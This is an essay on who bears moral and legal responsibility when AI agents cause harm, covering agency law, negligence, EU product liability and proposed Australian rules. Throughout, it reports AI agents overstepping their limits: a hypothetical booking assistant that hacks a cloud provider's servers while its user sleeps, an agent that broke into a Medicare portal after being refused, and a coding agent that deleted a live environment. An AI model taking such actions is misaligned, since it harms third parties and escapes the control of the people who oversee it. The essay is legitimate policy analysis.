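Somebody often gets the blame when an automated system fails, even though philosophers worry that nobody will be to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the nearest human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

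One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, which they had rarely done at that height. They made serious errors and stalled the aircraft. But blaming only the pilots ignores the role of the automation, which had given them little practice at flying by hand and then handed over control just when they needed that practice.

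The clinic could easily produce a moral crumple zone. Every Friday afternoon, a junior doctor has half an hour to sign about fifty discharge letters written by the agent, which gives her about 36 seconds per letter. After the stroke, an inquiry finds her signature on the patient's letter. She was the last person who could have prevented the discharge, but she had no say in the goal, the agent's permissions or the time allowed for checking. The director and the supplier had far more control, but their names aren't on the letter. If the doctor knew that she couldn't check the letters properly and told no one, she bears some of the blame, though much less than her signature suggests.

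Sparrow saw the same danger for officers. If an army insists that somebody must answer for every death a machine causes, it may punish an officer for something she couldn't control.

### By control or by role

Blaming people in proportion to the control they had is fairer to the junior doctor, but it is hard to apply. Kiener gives the example of a self-driving car that skids because its software mistook a gap in the fog for a clear road and its owner had fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither the software's error nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Each contributed only a part if causing something means supplying the force behind it, but each made all the difference if it means making a difference, since the crash would not have happened without both. Philosophers disagree about which account is right, so there is no agreed way to work out how much blame is proportionate.

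If responsibility is proportional to control, people can also reduce their responsibility by staying uninvolved. A director who never looks at the list of discharges has less control over them than one who reads it every morning, and so would be less responsible for them. To avoid this, we would have to count the control that people ought to have had, which depends on their roles.

Other writers therefore assign responsibility by role from the start. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by locating responsibility within the military chain of command. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person who takes a prestigious office should accept beforehand responsibility for what a machine does, even if nothing else connects her to it. The clinic could name a medical director who answers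 for every discharge. The patient would know whom to ask, and a candidate for the post would have a strong reason to learn what the agent can do before accepting.

But a person can't make herself guilty by agreeing to be. The medical director can promise to explain, apologise and put things right, and it is fair to hold her to that. If she did everything anyone could ask, the stroke would still not be her fault. The responsibility she accepts in advance looks more like Kiener's duty to answer than like blame, and blame can then be assigned according to the control each person had or should have had.

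The arrangement is fair only if she could have refused the role and has the power to carry it out properly, including by stopping the agent. A junior doctor who finds the Friday letters on her rota has neither that choice nor that power, and a more senior title wouldn't give her either.

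## Who is liable in law?

A court can order someone to compensate a victim even when that person is not morally to blame. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, his employer usually has to pay, even if she chose and trained him well. The law on people who act for others is a good starting point for AI agents, because human agents also have to interpret vague instructions.

### What a human agent may do

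The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which American courts often follow, summarises the law on agents. It defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and subject to her control. The agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told him to do and anything else necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, quotes the test for identifying those objectives. They are what the agent reasonably understands them to be when he decides how to act, given what the principal has said and what a reasonable person in his position would infer from the circumstances.

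Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on his principal's behalf, although she never mentioned petrol. In a harder case, described by Open Casebook, a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning signed a hospital admission form that included an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. The court held that he had no authority to do so. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports another hard case, in which roofers ordered and opened packs of shingles with contract terms printed on them. Those terms also required arbitration, but the court held that they bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers. Accepting the terms was part of buying the shingles, whereas giving up a client's right to sue a hospital has little to do with planning his estate.

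The agent's interpretation must also be up to date. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains that an agent must interpret instructions faithfully, as he reasonably thinks the principal would wish at the time he acts. Suppose the researcher tells a human assistant on Monday to delete the old recordings, and on Tuesday the assistant learns that nobody has finished analysing them. If he deletes them anyway because the instruction was clear, he may be failing in his duty to her.

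Liability to outsiders follows a different rule. An employer is liable for wrongs that her employee commits within the scope of his employment. Under the Restatement, an act falls outside that scope only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of his employer. If a driver speeds to deliver on time, against his employer's orders, he exceeds his authority but she is still liable. If he takes the van to the beach for the day, she probably isn't. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, sees this as an example of a general principle that people who act through agents should not thereby escape the consequences of their choices.

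### What changes when the agent is software

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense because it is not a person and can't agree to anything. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An AI agent also has no assets. A cyclist hit by an employee driving for work can sue both the driver and the employer, but if a court excuses everyone behind an AI agent, the victim has nobody to sue.

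Contract law has adapted fairly easily. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Problems arise when a rule depends on somebody's state of mind. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a dispute over two trading programs. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials and so lost access to market prices. A program belonging to another company, B2C2, then sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to cancel the trades as a mistake, but to do so it had to show that B2C2 had known about the mistake.

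The majority of the court considered what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and let the trades stand because he had not known of the mistake. The dissenting judge would have considered whether any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised an error. The majority's test suits a program that always does what its rules specify. It works badly for an agent that may choose something its programmer never thought about, because the court then has no relevant state of mind to examine.

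Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of looking for an actual intention. Courts would hold the people behind the program to objective standards of conduct, which in most cases would mean reasonable care in designing, training and using it. If the program does the work of a fiduciary, such as managing a client's savings, the standard would be the highest care, as it is for a human fiduciary. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

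Ayres and Balkin argue that the law sometimes requires proof of actual intention or knowledge mainly to protect human liberty. An American who criticises a public figure is liable for defamation only if she knew her statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, because otherwise people would be afraid to speak. A program has no such fear, but the people who use it still need that protection. Ayres and Balkin therefore apply the ordinary defamation rules to a person who publishes what a model wrote. They would treat it as malice if she designed her prompt to produce damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not the claims were true.

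The proposal is persuasive for compensation but less so for criminal liability. Where an offence requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose, Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether those who designed and used the program behaved reasonably. A developer could then go to prison because her carelessness led a program to do something that would not have been a crime if she had carelessly done it herself.

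Giving the software legal personality would not solve these problems. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that non-human legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, so making it a legal person would leave the victim with a defendant that has no money and nobody to answer for it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also conclude that the law can attribute an agent's conduct to people and companies without giving the agent its own legal status.

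### A break-in to book a class

IMDA's paper summarises discussions among more than twenty members of Singapore's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. In its main example, Alice uses a personal assistant that Company Y built on another company's model. She has given the assistant a link to a document, stored by a cloud provider, Z, that contains her telephone number and card details. In every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it makes purchases, opens sensitive data or does anything else with a high impact.

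One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get it. The break-in prolongs Z's downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. According to its chain of thought, the agent recognised that it would normally consult Alice about something like this, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

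The agent had apparently treated "ask me first" as lapsing when nobody was awake to answer. A human assistant could not reasonably have read the instruction that way, so he would have had no actual authority to break in. This helps to settle what went wrong between Alice and her assistant, but it leaves open who will compensate Z and its customers.

### Suing for negligence

Z and its customers could sue for negligence, but they would first have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. The working group agreed that carelessness by any of the companies could foreseeably harm people like them. But a duty in Singapore also requires a sufficiently close relationship, and Y has no relationship with Z's customers. If Y owes them a duty, it may owe one to everybody whose systems its agents could reach. An argument for a duty is that companies that sell software on a large scale know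 that strangers may suffer if it is unsafe, and people already expect them to repair security flaws.

Even if a duty exists, it isn't obvious who breached it. The model's developer could have trained it better to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and could have warned Y how often it failed to do so. Y could have tested the assistant for the same failures. The company that supplied the browser tool can argue that the tool worked properly. Alice had written a sensible safeguard and couldn't reasonably have stayed awake to watch. Z's security, in this example, met the industry standard. Y might be most exposed to liability if it relied entirely on the model to decide when to ask for approval. Y could easily have used ordinary software to block unapproved purchases, but blocking every way of breaking into a server is much harder.

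Causation is difficult to prove because the model's training, Y's design and Alice's request all contributed. The chain of thought might help Alice, since it suggests that the agent would have ignored a better-worded safeguard too. But a court would have to decide how far to trust it, because chains of thought often leave out what influenced the model. The companies that Z's customers want to sue also hold the best evidence. Some of the working group thought courts could manage this as they manage other complicated cases. Others thought it could be almost impossible for a claimant to find out what had gone wrong.

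Foreseeability is the most contested element, partly because the word covers three things: that some harm would occur, what type of harm it would be, and how it would come about. A defendant usually doesn't need to have foreseen how the harm would come about. If a company's trading agent loses clients' money by stealing from other accounts, the company can't avoid liability by arguing that it expected only bad trades, because financial loss was foreseeable. Y can argue that a data breach at a cloud provider is a different type of harm from any that people expect of a booking assistant. Some of the group answered that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so people who use them accept the risk. But if that were enough, every harm would be foreseeable and the requirement would never limit liability.

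*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues more narrowly, about American law, that a developer should not escape liability for personal injury merely because the injury came about in a novel or obscure way. Claimants' position has also grown stronger since the group finished its work in May 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, a developer can hardly claim that nobody expects an agent to break into a server when it meets an obstacle.

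### Treating the assistant as an employee or a product

The working group didn't apply vicarious liability, the rule for employers, to Alice's case. That rule would remove the need to prove that Y or Alice was careless. A human employee who broke into Z's servers to book the class would be trying to serve his employer's purpose, so under the Restatement his act would probably fall within the scope of his employment, even though he had been told to ask.

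But the rule requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and software is not an employee. A court or legislature that extended the rule by analogy would also have to decide who the employer was. Under the Restatement's test, the employer is whoever controls the manner and means of the work. Y seems the better candidate, because Alice chose the task but Y chose the tools, the standing instructions and the model. If Alice were the employer, a private person trying to get a place in a class could owe compensation for an entire data breach.

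Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. Singapore has such rules only in narrow areas, and IMDA reports that they don't cover losses from AI. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does cover them, because it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but a court can presume the defect or the link when technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely. A court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability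 to learn after sale. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

If the case happened in Europe, the directive would probably compensate nobody, even though an agent that breaks into a server to book a class is surely less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Only individuals can claim under the directive, which rules out Z. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The agent published the customers' data without destroying any of it, and their losses were purely financial, which the directive leaves to other laws. Some customers might have a claim under data protection law. Otherwise they would have to prove fault under national law. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made that easier, but the European Commission has withdrawn the proposal (Medsker and Virmani, 2026, *The accountability vacuum*).

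### "The AI did it"

Air Canada tried a version of this defence in 2024. Its chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who asked about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, that he could pay full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal described the airline as arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. The phrase is the tribunal's, although The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* quotes it as the airline's. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812.

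*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and it was an easy case. Medsker and Virmani point out that the harm was distinct, the victim was identifiable, the cause was simple and a suitable tribunal was available. Moffatt was also the airline's customer, so it clearly owed him a duty. Z's customers can be identified, but they have none of the other advantages.

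California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system autonomously caused the harm. It applies to Alice, Y and the developer, but they could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. For example, Y could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and a jury might find that hard to distinguish from the barred argument.

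### Duties to oversee

The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties before anything goes wrong. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject the system's output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

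None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules won't apply to Alice's assistant even then, because booking classes isn't a listed use. IMDA notes that the Act doesn't treat people who use AI for private purposes as deployers.

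The requirement of authority is the most useful part of Article 26 of the EU AI Act. A junior doctor with 36 seconds per letter and no power to stop the agent would not meet it. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is weaker, since trained doctors have followed errors planted in a model's output. A breach of the Act leads to penalties from a regulator rather than compensation for victims. But under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Act may therefore eventually help some victims get compensation.

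### The Medicare portal

The agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 did much the same as Alice's assistant, and the case shows what existing law can do about it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age, reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. On 18 June (the 19th in Australia), the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that gives researchers aggregate figures.

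When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It needed no account or password. OpenAI later told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

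The request did not include breaking in, and a human researcher would have understood that the task didn't authorise him to get round a refusal. If he had done it anyway, his employer would probably have been liable for any damage under the American rule, because he would have been trying to do his employer's work. In this case there was little damage to claim for beyond the cost of investigating.

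Criminal law was no easier to apply. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intend the access and know it is unauthorised. The agent received clear refusals, but it isn't a person, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew what it was doing at the time.

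The delay in telling the Australian government is easier to judge than the break-in, because people decided when to tell it. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after its staff had recorded it. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody dealt with it until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

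OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but should have informed those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies can currently decide whether to disclose such incidents.

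On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create a new regulator and set a deadline for reporting incidents, and will consider an offence of failing to prevent harm, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

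An offence of failing to prevent harm would avoid the problem of the agent's state of mind, because the prosecution would examine the company's precautions instead. Edison notes in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the government has not yet defined how much a company must have known or how careless it must have been. The reporting rules matter just as much, because a company that faces punishment for incidents only it can discover has a reason not to look for them. The government apparently recognises this, since it expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report in time.

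American regulators are at an earlier stage. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later, it sent both companies civil subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers records of safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and has done so when companies failed to reasonably protect consumers' data. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should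 be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. A subpoena is only a demand for information, and the FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

### Three ways to allocate the loss

Lawmakers can make somebody pay regardless of fault, make people pay if they supervise an AI agent carelessly, or let the parties settle liability by contract, and each option encourages different behaviour.

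| Rule | User | Deployer | Developer | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the companies | Has less reason to be careful | Tests more, limits what the agent can do, buys insurance | Does the same, if victims or deployers can claim against it | Companies face unlimited claims for harm they could not prevent |
| Fault, with a duty to supervise | Sets clear limits and checks what she reasonably can | Monitors the agent and keeps records of it | Tests the model and discloses its weaknesses | Victims can't prove fault, or nobody was at fault |
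| Contract | Accepts terms she can't negotiate | Bargains with the developer and disclaims liability to users | Disclaims liability to deployers | Outsiders get nothing, and weaker parties carry the risk |

The Business Times is mostly wrong to object that, under strict liability, a company has no incentive to test its agent properly because it has to pay either way. Suppose Y's agents break into other companies' systems ten times a year, and each break-in costs the victims $50,000. Testing costs $200,000 a year and would prevent six of the ten. Under strict liability, Y would pay $500,000 a year without testing and $400,000 with it, including the cost of the testing.

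Under strict liability, Y pays $500,000 if it doesn't test. If it tests, it pays $200,000 for testing and $200,000 for the remaining four break-ins, so it saves $100,000. Under a fault rule, Y also tests if the courts consider testing part of reasonable care, but the victims bear the $200,000 in losses from the remaining break-ins.

Suppose Y's engineers know of a further change that would cost $60,000 and prevent two more break-ins, and no court would ever find out if they didn't make it. Strict liability gives Y a reason to make the change, because it would save $100,000 in compensation. Under a fault rule, Y wouldn't have that reason, because it has already done everything a court would expect. This is an advantage of strict liability when outsiders understand so little about how these systems work.

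The objection does hold if Y pays the same however many break-ins occur, for example because its insurer charges every company the same premium. It also holds if Y is too small to pay and would go bankrupt. It applies to users too, since Alice might give her assistant riskier tasks if Y always paid. The more serious objection is that an agent can harm an unlimited number of strangers in unlimited ways, so strict liability could keep useful products off the market. IMDA's working group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, to consumer products or to a maximum sum. It also considered having one company compensate victims first and then recover shares from the others, so that victims wouldn't wait while the companies argued.

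A fault rule is fairer to careful companies, and most of the group thought existing law, including negligence, could handle many cases. A fault rule can also require supervision to match the risk, with monitoring for routine tasks and a person's approval for serious ones. Its weakness is that when everyone took reasonable care, as may be true in Alice's case, the loss stays with people who never chose to use an agent.

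A duty to supervise can also turn the supervisor into a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. Medsker and Virmani describe an outage at Amazon in December 2025, when its coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect and decided to delete and rebuild the whole environment that customers were using. The outage lasted 13 hours, and Amazon attributed it to user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, but a court applying a duty to supervise would have to ask who had set the engineer's permissions and whether the engineer could have intervened before the deletion was complete.

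Contracts work well between companies that can negotiate. If a company's agent buys supplies all week and a person reviews the purchases on Fridays, the company can ask its suppliers for the right to cancel within seven days. Alice is in a much weaker position. In its terms, Y makes her responsible for everything the agent does and warns that it "may sometimes take unexpected actions". Singapore and other countries limit such disclaimers, but if courts accepted this one, she would carry a risk that she can neither measure nor control. Z's customers aren't parties to Y's terms, so Y can't use the terms to take away their claims, but the customers can't rely on any promise in the terms either.

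These rules can be combined. Contracts could divide the cost between Y and the developer, and a fault rule could apply to Alice, who would owe something only if she had been careless. For strangers like Z's customers, strict liability up to a fixed limit seems better than either, because they had no say in how much the agent could do and no way to find out who was at fault. Y chose to sell an assistant that could act while its user was asleep, and Y can set its price to cover the occasional break-in.
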